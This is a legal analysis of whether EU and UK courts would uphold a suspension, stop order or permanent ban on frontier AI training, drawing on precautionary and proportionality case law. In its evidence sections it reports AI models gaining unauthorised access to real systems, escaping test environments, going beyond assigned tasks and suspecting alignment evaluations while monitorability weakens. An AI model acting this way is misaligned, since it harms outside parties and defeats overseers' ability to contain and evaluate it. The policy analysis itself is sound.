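The court held that politicians may depart from the scientific committee's advice if they give reasons of comparable scientific quality. The Council could do this because it had reports from other national and international bodies, and the committee itself had accepted parts of the case against virginiamycin. The regulation also required a review of the ban before the end of 2000. A government could thus suspend frontier training against the advice of its own AI safety institute, but it would need other technical evidence to support its disagreement.

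### Pesticides and honeybees

The neonicotinoid cases show in the most detail how a precautionary restriction survives a court challenge. Neonicotinoids are insecticides that farmers often apply to seeds, and the growing plant then carries them into its pollen and nectar. After misuse killed honeybee colonies, the Commission asked the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) in 2011 to review how regulators assessed the risk to bees. In March 2012 two studies in *Science* suggested that even ordinary doses could endanger colonies.

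In January 2013, EFSA found high acute risks from dust during sowing and from residues in nectar and pollen, but it listed many gaps in the data, including on long-term effects on colonies. In May, the Commission banned most outdoor uses of three neonicotinoids on around a hundred crops, including maize and oilseed rape. Bayer and Syngenta challenged the restrictions, and Syngenta claimed at least €367.9 million in compensation. The General Court rejected their arguments, including those based on property rights and the freedom to conduct a business (Bozzini and Stokes, 2018, *Court Upholds Restrictions on Neonicotinoids*).

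Bayer appealed, arguing that the Commission had rushed. In *Bayer CropScience and Bayer v Commission* (2021), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that an exhaustive risk assessment cannot be required when the precautionary principle applies, because the principle exists for situations in which the science is incomplete. The Commission did not have to wait for ongoing studies or give Bayer time to carry out new ones. An AI developer that wants a suspension postponed until it has finished another round of safety tests could get the same answer.

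The Commission had also banned spraying the products on leaves, although EFSA had examined only seed and soil treatments. To do this, the Commission needed reasonable grounds to assume that spraying posed a similar risk. It argued that the insecticide travels down from the leaves through the plant. The General Court found this insufficient because it rested on a single study of a different, less toxic substance. The Commission also argued that spray falls on the soil, where the roots can absorb it, and the court accepted this.

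An authority that has tested only one company's model needs a specific reason to think the other models are similarly dangerous before it suspends everybody's training. Comparable computing power and training methods would be such a reason, but the fact that they are all frontier models is not enough.

The ban on amateur use is also relevant to AI. Neither side knew how often gardeners misused the products, but in one survey 34% of people said they read the labels only sometimes or never. The Court of Justice held that the Commission could take into account how hard it is to check what amateurs do. By analogy, an authority may reject a milder rule for AI developers if it has no practical way to check whether they follow it.

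The Commission needed "solid and convincing evidence" that cast reasonable doubt on whether the insecticides still met the approval criteria. Once it had that evidence, the producer had to show that they did. This rule depends on pesticide law, which bans the sale of a product unless its active substances are approved. Probably the biggest difference between the two fields is that training an AI model requires no such approval, so a developer does not have to prove that a training run is safe unless legislators pass a law requiring it.

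### Where the Commission lost

A Bayer spokesperson complained that the ruling gave the Commission "almost carte blanche" to review approvals on the slightest evidence (Insurance Journal, 2021). The complaint has some basis, because the Court held that the Commission may start a review at any time without new scientific findings, but the Commission still needs stronger grounds to restrict a product.

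The Commission lost a similar case on the day Bayer lost at first instance. It had restricted another insecticide, fipronil, without comparing the likely consequences of acting with those of doing nothing. The General Court held that this breached the precautionary principle itself and annulled most of the restrictions at the request of the manufacturer, BASF (General Court of the European Union, *The General Court confirms the validity of the restrictions*, 2018).

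The comparison can be simple. In the neonicotinoids case, it was enough that officials had sent their commissioner a note mentioning the economic effects of a ban, an industry study and the limited information on alternatives. They did not have to calculate costs precisely, because the necessary figures are often unknown when the precautionary principle applies. A government would fail this test only through carelessness, which sometimes happens when governments act in a hurry.

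### The minimum for a precautionary halt

The EU courts have applied the precautionary principle to risks to public health, safety and the environment. Most of the cases concern food, medicines and chemicals, and none concerns AI, but a danger to human life from an escaped model would clearly count as a risk to public safety. The principle only guides authorities in using powers they already have, so it would not give the Commission the powers it lacks over training runs. Ferri, who has studied the EU courts' case law on emergencies, cautions that some structural aspects of the principle are still unclear.

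An authority with the power to halt training first needs a scientific assessment, as thorough as the circumstances allow, from competent and independent experts. For the EU, the scientific panel that advises the AI Office would be an obvious choice. The Commission banned British beef within a week, so a few days might be enough after a serious incident. A suspension planned months in advance would need a much fuller report.

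That assessment must show more than a hypothetical risk. A statement that a future model might cause terrible harm would not meet the *Pfizer* standard, even if many respected scientists signed it. The experts should describe how the harm could happen, which parts of that account are supported by tests or incidents, and how serious the outcome would be. A very severe harm can justify action at a lower probability, but the authority must still give some reason to think the probability is not negligible.

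The authority must also compare the effects of halting the work with those of letting it continue, and review its decision as knowledge grows. EU food law, which contains the only legislative definition of the precautionary principle, describes precautionary measures as provisional and requires authorities to review them within a reasonable time. Review is easier for pesticides than for AI, because scientists can keep studying an insecticide after farmers stop using it. A complete stop to frontier training could prevent some of the experiments that would show whether the stop is still necessary. An authority that allows no controlled tests during a suspension may therefore find it hard to explain, after several renewals, how it expected to gather new evidence.

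### Travel bans during the pandemic

A suspension that covers every developer above a threshold will also stop some whose work is safe. The Court of Justice accepted a similarly broad measure in *Nordic Info* (2023). In July 2020 Belgium prohibited non-essential travel to countries it classified as red because of their COVID-19 figures. It classified Sweden as red, and the Belgian travel agency Nordic Info cancelled its summer trips there. Belgium reclassified Sweden as orange a few days later, and the agency sued for its losses, according to Agence Europe's *One Member State may prohibit non-essential travel to other EU countries*.

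The Court held that a state may impose such a ban on everyone without showing that each traveller is infected. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *COVID-19* (2023), a press release on the judgment, adds that the rules must give reasons and be clear, precise, non-discriminatory and proportionate, and that people must be able to challenge them. The Court left the Belgian judges to decide whether the ban was proportionate.

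The judgment supports a general suspension better than the pesticide cases do in one respect, because it concerned restrictions on people's movements, not just on the sale of a product, in response to a fast-moving danger. But in July 2020 governments knew that the virus was killing people and could count infections in each country every week. No comparable statistics exist for dangerous AI models.

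Patrycja Dąbrowska-Kłosińska, in *EU Court of Justice on Travel Bans and Border Controls*, describes the ruling as deferential to national powers. *Laws of Fear in the EU* argues more broadly that the precautionary principle transforms how proportionality works in EU law. This might happen because a milder measure nearly always leaves some possible risk, so an authority allowed to act on possible risks can nearly always say that the milder measure is not enough. The requirement that the risk be more than hypothetical prevents this only if judges examine the evidence.

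### How the Strasbourg court defers to governments

The European Court of Human Rights has no precautionary doctrine as developed as the EU's. It relies on the margin of appreciation, the discretion it leaves to states, which varies with the right and the subject and is wide for property. In *James v United Kingdom* (1986), the trustees of the Duke of Westminster's estate objected to a law that let long-term tenants buy their houses from their landlords. The court ruled against the trustees, saying it would respect Parliament's view of the public interest unless that view was manifestly without reasonable foundation.

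Much of the Convention's protection for researchers falls under freedom of expression, which governments have less latitude to restrict. They must show a pressing social need. The way a country adopts a general rule can still be decisive. In *Animal Defenders International v United Kingdom* (2013), the court upheld a ban on political advertising on television by nine votes to eight. It gave considerable weight to Parliament's and the British courts' careful examination of the ban and its alternatives.

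A parliament that wants to suspend frontier training can therefore strengthen its legal position by holding hearings, publishing the expert evidence and debating exemptions. A single developer will then find it harder to argue in Strasbourg that the rule is unfair in its own case. A minister who acts alone and overnight has no such record and would have to rely on urgency to justify the suspension.

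### Two British sanctions cases

British judges decide for themselves whether a measure is proportionate, while giving weight to the government's expertise. The leading case is *Bank Mellat v HM Treasury (No 2)* (2013), in which the court struck down an order against a single company. In 2009 the Treasury had prohibited the entire British financial sector from dealing with Bank Mellat, an Iranian bank, to hinder Iran's nuclear weapons programme.

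The Supreme Court applied a four-stage test, set out by Lord Sumption, that largely matches the Charter's proportionality test. The outcome depends on an "exacting analysis of the factual case" for the measure (Lord Sumption, quoted in UK Human Rights Blog, 2013).

The bank had unknowingly served two companies involved in the Iranian weapons programmes, despite conscientious checks. Any Iranian bank could have been used in the same way, and the Treasury could not adequately explain why it had singled out this one. The bank won on this point by five votes to four. It also won, by six votes to three, on the separate ground that the Treasury had given it no notice or chance to respond before making the order, according to UKSC Blog's *New Judgment* (2013).

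Lord Reed dissented, but judges often cite his discussion of the test, and UK Human Rights Blog's guide *An ABC on proportionality* (2013) is based on it. He warned that a judge with any imagination can always think of a slightly less drastic measure than the government's, so courts should allow the government some latitude when they ask whether a milder measure would have been enough.

An order stopping a single developer could fail for the same reason as the Treasury's order. If five companies are training similar models with similar security, the authority must explain why it stopped only one. A good explanation would be specific to that company, such as a sandbox escape or a failed inspection, rather than a general need to start somewhere.

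The government was much more successful in *Shvidler* (2025), where the Supreme Court dismissed two appeals against sanctions imposed after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. Britain had frozen the worldwide assets of Eugene Shvidler, a Russian-born British businessman, and detained a yacht in London owned by Dalston Projects, which appealed separately. Zybutz (2025) explains in *Supreme Court upholds sanctions on Eugene Shvidler and Dalston Projects* that the court confirmed its duty to assess proportionality for itself but gave the government a wide margin in judging how best to respond to Russia.

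The majority accepted that sanctions work through their combined effect, so the government did not have to prove that freezing one man's money would change Russian policy. A government could use this argument against a developer that says its training run adds little to the total risk. It could also point out that the Court accepted severe measures with no end date.

Lord Leggatt dissented in Shvidler's case, and the Law Gazette quotes him as calling sanctions on a British citizen "a serious invasion of liberty". Public Law for Everyone's *The Supreme Court's judgment in Shvidler* (2025) compares his dissent with Lord Atkin's in *Liversidge v Anderson*, a wartime case in which the other judges accepted the Home Secretary's word that he had reason to detain a man without trial. Later judges agreed with Lord Atkin, so the courts' current deference to the government may not last.

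The two cases are hard to reconcile, but their subject matter explains part of the difference. Judges have little expertise in how to influence the Russian government, but they regularly hear technical evidence and can compare one developer's security with another's. Courts would probably defer to an order based on secret intelligence about a foreign state, as in *Shvidler*, and review one based on test results more closely, as in *Bank Mellat*.

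### The duty to protect life

Article 2 of the Convention obliges states to take appropriate steps against serious risks to life, including those that private companies create. A state can cite this duty to help justify a halt, but it can also be held responsible under the same duty for failing to act.

The European Court of Human Rights applied this duty under scientific uncertainty in *Cannavacciuolo and Others v. Italy* (2025). For decades, criminal groups and businesses had illegally dumped, buried and burned hazardous waste in the Terra dei Fuochi ("Land of Fires"), an area near Naples with about 2.9 million inhabitants. Italian authorities had known about the dumping since at least the early 1990s, and in 1996 a parliamentary inquiry reported rising cancer rates. An informer described the scheme to parliament in 1997, but his evidence stayed secret until 2013.

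Italy argued that nobody had proved a causal link between the pollution and the illnesses of particular applicants. The court replied that the applicants did not need to prove one. The risk to life was "sufficiently serious, genuine and ascertainable", and the authorities could not use uncertainty as an excuse when their duty included investigating the risk. Otherwise a state could escape its duty by not investigating. The court found a violation and gave Italy two years to introduce a comprehensive strategy.

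Heri (2025), in *Vindicating the ECtHR's Role in Environmental Matters*, notes that the judgment stands out for its focus on the right to life. The court has not consistently taken this approach since. A few months later, in *L.F. and Others v Italy*, a case about long-term pollution in Salerno, it found a breach of the right to private life but refused to consider the complaint under Article 2. Radina (2025), in *Is Article 8 Enough?*, attributes the finding to a flexible use of the precautionary principle.

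### Whether the duty covers AI

The duty to protect life covers any activity that may endanger life, and nothing in it excludes AI. The Strasbourg court has applied it to nuclear tests, waste sites and a reservoir. A government could hardly claim that it did not know of the risk after years of public warnings from AI developers themselves.

The harder requirement is a "real and imminent" risk, which means a serious and sufficiently ascertainable danger that is close to the applicants in both place and time. People in the Terra dei Fuochi had lived among the pollution for years and could not avoid it. Someone who fears that a model trained next year might cause a catastrophe cannot show anything similar. A patient would have a much better case if an escaped model had already disabled the computers of several nearby hospitals and the government had done nothing to stop it.

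Campaign groups would also struggle to bring such a case. In *Cannavacciuolo*, the court rejected the environmental associations' claims because the pollution did not directly affect them, and it confined the special rules that let associations sue over climate change to that subject. An organisation such as ControlAI would need individual applicants who could show they were personally at risk.

Even if somebody won, the court would be unlikely to order a halt, because states can choose how to meet their obligations and the court may not impose an impossible or disproportionate burden on them. Italy first had to find out where the pollution was and how dangerous it was. It also had to manage the risks it found, act against the dumping, and tell residents what they needed to know to protect themselves.

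For AI, the equivalent would be to test models, investigate incidents and warn people who might be affected. A government that refused to investigate would be in a weaker position than one that investigated and chose strict supervision over a halt. This work would also produce much of the evidence a government needs to defend a halting order against a developer.

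## Applying the proportionality test to a suspension of frontier AI research

Suppose another frontier model breaks into outsiders' computers during testing, and the EU responds with a regulation that imposes a 90-day suspension, renewable after a review, on all training in the EU above the AI Act's threshold of 10²⁵ operations. A developer challenges the regulation, and the case reaches the Court of Justice.

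The developer's first arguments would probably fail. The legislature itself imposed the suspension, so the developer can't object that the Commission acted without legal authority. It could argue that the EU had no power to legislate, but the EU would rely on its power to harmonise national rules for the internal market, one of the legal bases of the AI Act. In *Swedish Match* (2004), the Court upheld an EU ban on selling a type of oral tobacco under an earlier version of that power. The suspension also leaves the essence of each right intact.

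Protecting people from dangerous AI is clearly a legitimate aim. The regulation should specify whether the suspension is meant to contain models, to gain time to prepare for much more capable AI, or both. Containment here means keeping models from acting on the outside world during development until inspectors have checked the developers' security.

### The evidence of danger

The government would probably cite incidents first. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts of its models' activity and found four cases in which a Claude model gained unauthorised access to real systems during cybersecurity tests. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the models online.

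Another incident occurred at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body that tests frontier models. Claude Mythos 5 had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), in 9 of 43 runs the model went beyond its task in ways that affected real people and organisations.

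These incidents show that the risk of further intrusions is real, but not that a catastrophe is likely. The developer would argue that isolated break-ins can't justify stopping a whole industry.

Its best evidence would come from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment (models pursuing aims their developers did not intend) as low, up from an earlier rating of very low. In October, METR's best guess was that this rating was right (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*).

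The reviewers' reasons for considering the risk low are less helpful to the developer. They mainly cited the models' limited capabilities, not Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They considered the evidence in Anthropic's internal report far too weak to rule out misalignment with confidence, and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Their review was also fairly brief and relied only on that report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it removed nothing.

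If limited capabilities are the main protection, it matters how fast they are growing. OpenAI estimated in November that its agents had completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help in October, up from 23% in March, with task length measured by how long a person would take. For tasks of four to eight hours, the estimate rose from 13% to 35%, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026).

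These figures support the claim that AI is speeding up its own development, which could leave an authority less time to react. They are not in themselves evidence of danger, because OpenAI wants its agents to complete research tasks. The results were also uneven, with agents succeeding 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% of the time at writing the code that serves models to users. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports OpenAI's view that humans are still central to AI development.

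METR's other work supports the government's concern about speed. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities were also becoming harder to measure. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research.

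AISI's December report examines whether people could catch a misbehaving model in time. Developers increasingly use one AI model to review another's actions and written reasoning. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, tracked the properties that make such review possible and found that many were weakening, some faster than they had expected. In one test, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases, according to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). If a model behaves well because it suspects a test, its good results are weak evidence of how it will behave elsewhere.

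This evidence gives the government a respectable case. The risk is low mainly because models are not yet capable enough. They are quickly becoming more capable, while the monitoring that would then have to limit the risk is getting weaker. Models have already broken into real systems. The government can therefore give the Court a plausible account of how serious harm could happen, with several parts supported by tests or incidents.

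The developer would reply that nobody has estimated how likely a catastrophe is within the next 90 days. It could cite *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026), which calls the science of loss-of-control risk "nascent" and says there is no settled way to measure whether a model might try to undermine human control. The government could cite the same paper, because without good measurements, companies can't show that their models are safe. But the law doesn't require developers to prove a training run safe, so uncertainty alone isn't enough for the government to justify a suspension.

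The Court would probably accept that the risk of a much worse incident is more than hypothetical. But neither METR nor AISI assessed this particular suspension, so the EU should not rely on them alone. It should also ask its own scientific panel for an opinion and explain why METR's low-risk rating is not decisive.

### Whether a European suspension would help

Suspending frontier training in Europe would remove the risk that a model escapes from a European data centre while being trained there. But a developer would argue that the suspension moves the danger without reducing it. Most frontier training takes place outside Europe, and a model that escapes in Texas can reach a hospital in Lyon just as easily. A European developer might also rent chips abroad and continue training there.

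The spread of open-weight models, which anyone can download, strengthens this argument. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compared them with the best publicly available closed models and found that on 3 December the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, matched a score that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) put the gap at about four months on other measures. So within three or four months, Europeans will probably be able to download models roughly as capable as today's best public ones, whatever the EU does about training.

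A 90-day suspension that stopped only the leading companies would also give the others time to catch up, since the gap Raschka found is almost exactly that long. He compared only public models, though, and notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private ones, so the true gap could be larger.

The EU could reply that a measure only has to contribute to its aim. In *Urgenda* (2019), the Dutch Supreme Court rejected the government's argument that the Netherlands' share of the world's emissions was too small to matter, and the Strasbourg court took a similar view in *KlimaSeniorinnen v Switzerland* (2024). These rulings make it harder to dismiss a partial contribution as worthless, but they don't prove that a state may restrict rights for a small benefit, because both cases were about states that did too little.

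That argument works only if some training stops rather than moves. This is fairly realistic over 90 days, because a developer that owns a data centre in Europe can't ship it abroad and may not find enough spare chips elsewhere. Over several years, however, it could build its next data centre in another country.

The EU could also bar from its market any model trained above the threshold during the 90 days, wherever the training took place. In a 2011 case brought by US airlines, the Court let the EU charge for emissions over a flight's whole route because the plane took off or landed in the EU. A sales ban would discourage developers from moving abroad, but it would restrict many more companies, and some might just delay releasing their models in Europe.

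Support for an international agreement is another legitimate aim. A temporary suspension would make the EU's offer more credible, since it can hardly ask other governments to stop training while its own companies carry on. Developers have shown some interest in coordinating. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has proposed "common limits" that each company would promise not to cross until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, welcomed the idea of shared measures on the company's behalf.

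The Court would want signs that the EU was pursuing an agreement. It held in a 2009 case about Austrian dental clinics that a restriction must pursue its aim consistently and systematically. Ongoing talks with Canada or the United Kingdom would help. If a year passed without any talks, a sentence in the preamble would not be enough.

### Setting the threshold

A suspension with a badly chosen threshold could miss the models it is supposed to stop. Kaplan disclosed in December that Anthropic had trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, including some that advanced the frontier. A suspension that began at 10²⁶ would therefore not have covered much of that work, and the developer could argue that the suspension was both harmful and useless.

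According to the Chinese technology site ITHome (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that relying on a 10²⁶ threshold alone had already left the Hugging Face incident outside regulation. Since June, Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10²⁵ for regulating large developers, although it expects this to affect its own models more than most competitors'. The EU could cite that recommendation to support its own threshold, but Anthropic did not propose halting everything above it.

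The lower threshold would cover many more data centres. If each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, a cluster of 10,000 chips would take about 289 days to reach 10²⁶ operations (10²⁶ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁸) seconds) and about 29 days to reach 10²⁵. In *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) called Anthropic's disclosure bad news for international agreements that depend on monitoring large clusters. Another user pointed out that Anthropic's newest and most capable models may still have used more than 10²⁶ operations.

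A suspension with a threshold of 10²⁵ training operations would also stop some models that are no more dangerous than those already on sale. The EU could defend that threshold because the AI Act already presumes systemic risk at that level, and because nobody can fully test a model's capabilities before training it. The threshold would need adjusting as training methods improve. If better methods cut the necessary computing by two-thirds each year, a model that needs 3 × 10²⁵ operations now would need only 10²⁵ a year later.

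The calculation must include reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model practises tasks and software scores its attempts. Cotra reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both slowed this stage to improve safety after the recent incidents, so an order that counted only the first stage would leave out work that the companies themselves thought risky. Pachocki suggests basing limits partly on pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage. Kaplan similarly objects that this figure doesn't depend on reinforcement learning.

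The suspension would probably pass the Court's lenient suitability test, at least for 90 days, if it used a threshold of 10²⁵ that covered all training.

### Milder measures

The developer's best chance is to show that a milder measure, most obviously containment rules, would protect people equally well. In all five incidents with Claude models described above, the model had internet access because someone had enabled it or left it on by mistake. The developer could argue that the EU should order companies to disconnect their test environments instead of suspending research.

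AISI's response to its own incident supports this argument. According to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), the institute paused its riskiest cybersecurity tests, tightened internet access, introduced real-time monitoring and reconsidered how it designed the tests. It resumed most of its evaluations about two months after reporting the incident.

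But containment rules only help if containment works. OpenAI's agent escaped its testing environment in July. In September, after a summer of publicity about such incidents, one of the company's research models gained limited internet access. OpenAI disclosed in *Managing frontier AI risk* in November that it had paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October. Verma (2026), in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them*, adds that people's ability to detect a loss of control has not kept pace with AI's capabilities. Anthropic's first search of its transcripts missed one of the four incidents.

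If the aim is containment, rules enforced through inspections would probably protect as well as a suspension once they were in force. The EU's best argument for a suspension is that developers should stop until inspectors have checked their systems. That justifies a short suspension, but it also means a developer that passes inspection should be allowed to resume before the 90 days end.

Mandatory evaluation is less likely to replace a suspension. It is feasible, since Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all took part in a pilot assessment of the risks from their internal AI agents (METR, *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, 2026). An evaluator can tell whether a model is good at hacking, but finding hidden aims is much harder if the model detects signs of a test.

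Evidence from companies also needs checking. When METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report, it agreed that the risk from automated research was very low but found the evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied partly on a small staff survey and had counted one missing answer as a "no". An evaluator with access to the model and the company's records could correct such mistakes, but would need time to do so.

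Reporting duties would burden developers much less than a suspension. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes publishing how much AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee the company's AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power. It also describes a plan to let outside evaluators work inside the company. This information would help the EU decide when to act, but it wouldn't stop a dangerous training run, so reporting can't fully replace a suspension.

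A licensing system could protect at least as well as a suspension, because no large training run would start without approval. Developers with good security would lose little time once the system was running. But the EU would first have to agree on standards and hire people who could apply them. Even the regulation on COVID-19 travel certificates, which the EU rushed through in 2021, took about three months from proposal to adoption. A suspension could provide protection while the EU sets up licensing. By the third or fourth renewal, judges would reasonably ask why the licensing system still wasn't ready.

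OpenAI's September pause shows that a developer can stop voluntarily and start again within two weeks, but not that a government can rely on developers to do so. The company decided when to stop and when its precautions were good enough, and its competitors were free to continue. If every developer paused voluntarily under outside inspection, it would be much harder to argue that a mandatory suspension would be safer.

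British developers would also quote AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), in which the institute says it is "not seeking to mandate requirements". They would argue that a ban can't be necessary if the government's own experts prefer voluntary standards. But AISI was describing its own role, not saying what Parliament should do, and it accepted in the same document that risks now emerge during development itself.

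If the EU's aim is to gain time, the most interesting alternative to a suspension is to slow research without stopping it. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that companies log what they use their chips for and limit the share that goes to improving capabilities. In its example, that share falls from 66% to 20%, so a company with 100,000 chips would move 46,000 of them to other work, such as serving customers. The company would lose far less than if those chips stood idle.

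The main problem is that a company could cheat by labelling capabilities research as something else. Dean and Larsen accept that their basic method is not robust enough, but argue that stronger audits could keep the error to about 6% even if companies tried to evade them. If such audits work, a limit on research could gain more time than repeated suspensions and burden developers less. Nobody has yet tried such a limit across the industry, so the Court would be unlikely to require it in the first 90 days after a serious incident.

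A first suspension would therefore probably pass the necessity test, but only narrowly. The developer's case improves with every renewal, because each one gives the EU another 90 days to put a milder system in place.

### Weighing the benefits and costs

If training resumed unchanged on day 91, the suspension would only have postponed the danger by three months. Suppose the suspension cost developers €2 billion and a serious accident would cost €200 billion. The suspension would be worth its cost only if it reduced the probability of that accident by at least 2 ÷ 200, or one percentage point. Courts don't require such a calculation, and the real figures are unknown, but the example shows why the EU has to explain what will happen during the 90 days.

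A good plan would have inspectors test every developer's containment, give developers time to repair the faults inspectors find, and try out monitoring on existing models. AISI's two months of work suggest that 90 days is reasonable. Outside inspectors examining several companies would need longer than the eleven days OpenAI took to check its own systems, a figure the developer would cite.

On the other side, a suspension would leave chips idle (costing up to about €493 million in the earlier example of a developer with €10 billion worth of them), make developers lose time against foreign competitors, and delay useful research, including some on safety. OpenAI's September post *Research acceleration* (2026) argued that automated research could help solve alignment and build defences against dangerous AI. It also accepted that the pace should depend on preserving human control and on informed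 democratic choices, which the government could cite in defence of the suspension.

An exemption for safety research would reduce this burden. Most academic work falls far below the threshold and needs no exemption. For larger safety experiments, the EU could let researchers apply to work in a secure facility and promise a decision within two weeks. The exemption should depend on what the experiment involves, because almost any training run can be described as safety research. If the EU exempted too many runs, it would also find it harder to defend the suspension as a serious attempt to reduce the danger.

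The renewal procedure may matter more than the length of the first suspension. For each renewal, the EU should have to publish new evidence, consider whether milder measures have become available, and say what has improved since the last review. Judges would probably accept a second 90 days if inspectors had found serious faults that developers had not yet repaired, but they would be more sceptical of a renewal that merely repeated the original reasons. It would also help to limit the number of renewals allowed without a new vote by the legislature.

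General compensation is probably unnecessary for a 90-day suspension, but a hardship fund for small developers would be sensible. Paying start-ups' chip rental for three months would cost the public much less than compensating the whole industry and would remove one of the strongest individual cases against the suspension.

The Court would probably uphold a first suspension that had these features. British judges applying the Convention would probably reach the same result for a similar law, especially if Parliament had examined the evidence. A suspension with a threshold of 10²⁶, no inspections and unlimited renewals could well fail, even if the evidence of danger were the same.

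### Stopping one developer

An order against a single developer needs stronger evidence, but about fewer facts. If a model has just escaped because its developer ignored a known fault, the authority can rely on that fault and doesn't have to prove much about the future of AI. It can require the developer to stop that run, and can lift the order once an inspector has confirmed the repair. Such an order is suitable for reducing the danger from that model, even though it does little about the danger from other developers' models.

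The authority still has to direct its order at the right developer. In the AISI incident, the British institute had deliberately provided internet access, and Mythos 5 ran without the safeguards that Anthropic builds into its generally released models. An order against Anthropic based only on that incident would look unfair, since government testers had designed the conditions. The order would be more reasonable if it addressed the model's tendency to go beyond its task, and if Anthropic planned to run the model with similar access.

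A suspension could also punish honesty, because Anthropic found and disclosed its four incidents itself. If authorities stop only the companies that report problems, other companies will have a reason not to look for them. An authority could avoid this by inspecting competitors too and by treating prompt disclosure as a reason for a shorter order. These steps would also help it explain why it had stopped one company while others carried on.

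Under these conditions, an order stopping a single developer is probably the easiest of the three to justify. It first needs a clear legal basis, however, and the AI Act does not provide one for stopping a training run. To keep the model out of use after the developer has repaired the fault, the authority would need a separate reason, such as a dangerous capability that a better sandbox cannot control.

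### Banning frontier development permanently

The evidence supports a permanent ban with forfeiture much less strongly than a temporary suspension. METR considered the risk from Anthropic's July models low, and AISI found that oversight was weakening but did not find that it had become impossible. These findings can justify a pause to investigate, but they don't yet show that no developer could ever train a frontier model safely.

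Relocation is a more serious problem for a permanent ban than for a suspension. Under a ban, developers would have years to move, and Europeans could still download foreign models that are a few months behind the frontier. The EU would lose expertise it might need to inspect those models. A binding agreement that included the United States and China would change this assessment considerably, because developers would have far fewer places to go.

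Licensing is also a much better alternative when the measure is permanent, because there is time to set it up. The government would have to explain why it must ban even developers that pass every inspection. It might argue that inspectors can't recognise a dangerously misaligned model, which is a serious argument given how often models suspect they are being tested. But a ban reviewed every few years would address that concern and could be lifted if inspection methods improved.

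The prison sentences and the automatic destruction of weights make the ban harder to justify as proportionate. On present evidence it would probably fail, although the Court has previously upheld open-ended bans under its lenient test. Removing automatic forfeiture and adding regular reviews and a licensed exception would improve its chances, but the measure would then be close to a licensing system.

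The assessments below are predictions based on analysis, not decided law. Each confidence level applies to an order with the better design features described above, where these are compatible with the model order.

| Step | Temporary general suspension | Single-developer stop order | Permanent ban with forfeiture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basis in law | Passes if the legislature adopts it (high confidence) | Passes under a new law, but probably not under the AI Act (medium) | Passes if the law defines the offence clearly (medium) |
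| Essence of the rights | Passes (high) | Passes (high) | Probably passes, with more doubt for research than for business (low) |
| Legitimate aim | Passes (high) | Passes (high) | Passes (high) |
| More than a hypothetical risk | Probably passes (medium) | Passes if the developer's own model caused an incident (high) | Probably passes, but the evidence supports a temporary measure better (medium) |
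| Suitability | Probably passes at 10²⁵ operations (medium) | Passes for the risk from that model (high) | Doubtful without an international agreement (low) |
| Necessity | Probably passes for the first 90 days, with less chance at each renewal (low) | Probably passes until the developer repairs the fault (medium) | Probably fails because licensing is available (medium) |
| Balance | Probably passes with inspections, exemptions and reviews (medium) | Probably passes if the developer can get the order lifted (medium) | Probably fails (medium) |
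| Overall | Probably lawful at first (medium) | Probably lawful with specific evidence and a new legal basis (medium) | Probably unlawful on present evidence (medium) |

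## Emergency derogation under Article 15 of the Convention

All of these predictions assume that ordinary human rights law applies. But in a grave enough emergency, a state can suspend some of its Convention duties through a formal step called a derogation. European governments have derogated because of terrorism, war, an attempted coup and a pandemic. None has done so because of AI, and a government that tried would have to rely on cases that are mostly about detaining people without trial.

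### The conditions

Under Article 15, a state may derogate only during war or another "public emergency threatening the life of the nation". Its measures may go no further than the situation strictly requires and must be consistent with its other duties under international law.

A derogation can fail because it conflicts with the state's other obligations under international law. The European Court of Human Rights' *Article 15* page lists a 2024 judgment in which Turkey's measures against Aydın Sefa Akay, a United Nations judge, were inconsistent with his diplomatic immunity. A government that stopped only American or Chinese AI developers would have to check whether doing so breached its trade treaties, although these usually contain security exceptions.

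The state must also tell the Secretary General of the Council of Europe what it has done and why. It usually sends a letter with copies of the emergency laws, and the Secretary General informs the other member states. According to the European Court of Human Rights' *Guide on Article 15 of the European Convention on Human Rights* (2023), the state can act first and notify afterwards. A twelve-day delay was acceptable in an Irish case, but a three-month delay was too long when Britain introduced emergency measures in Cyprus in the 1950s. Article 15 does not apply without an official and public notice.

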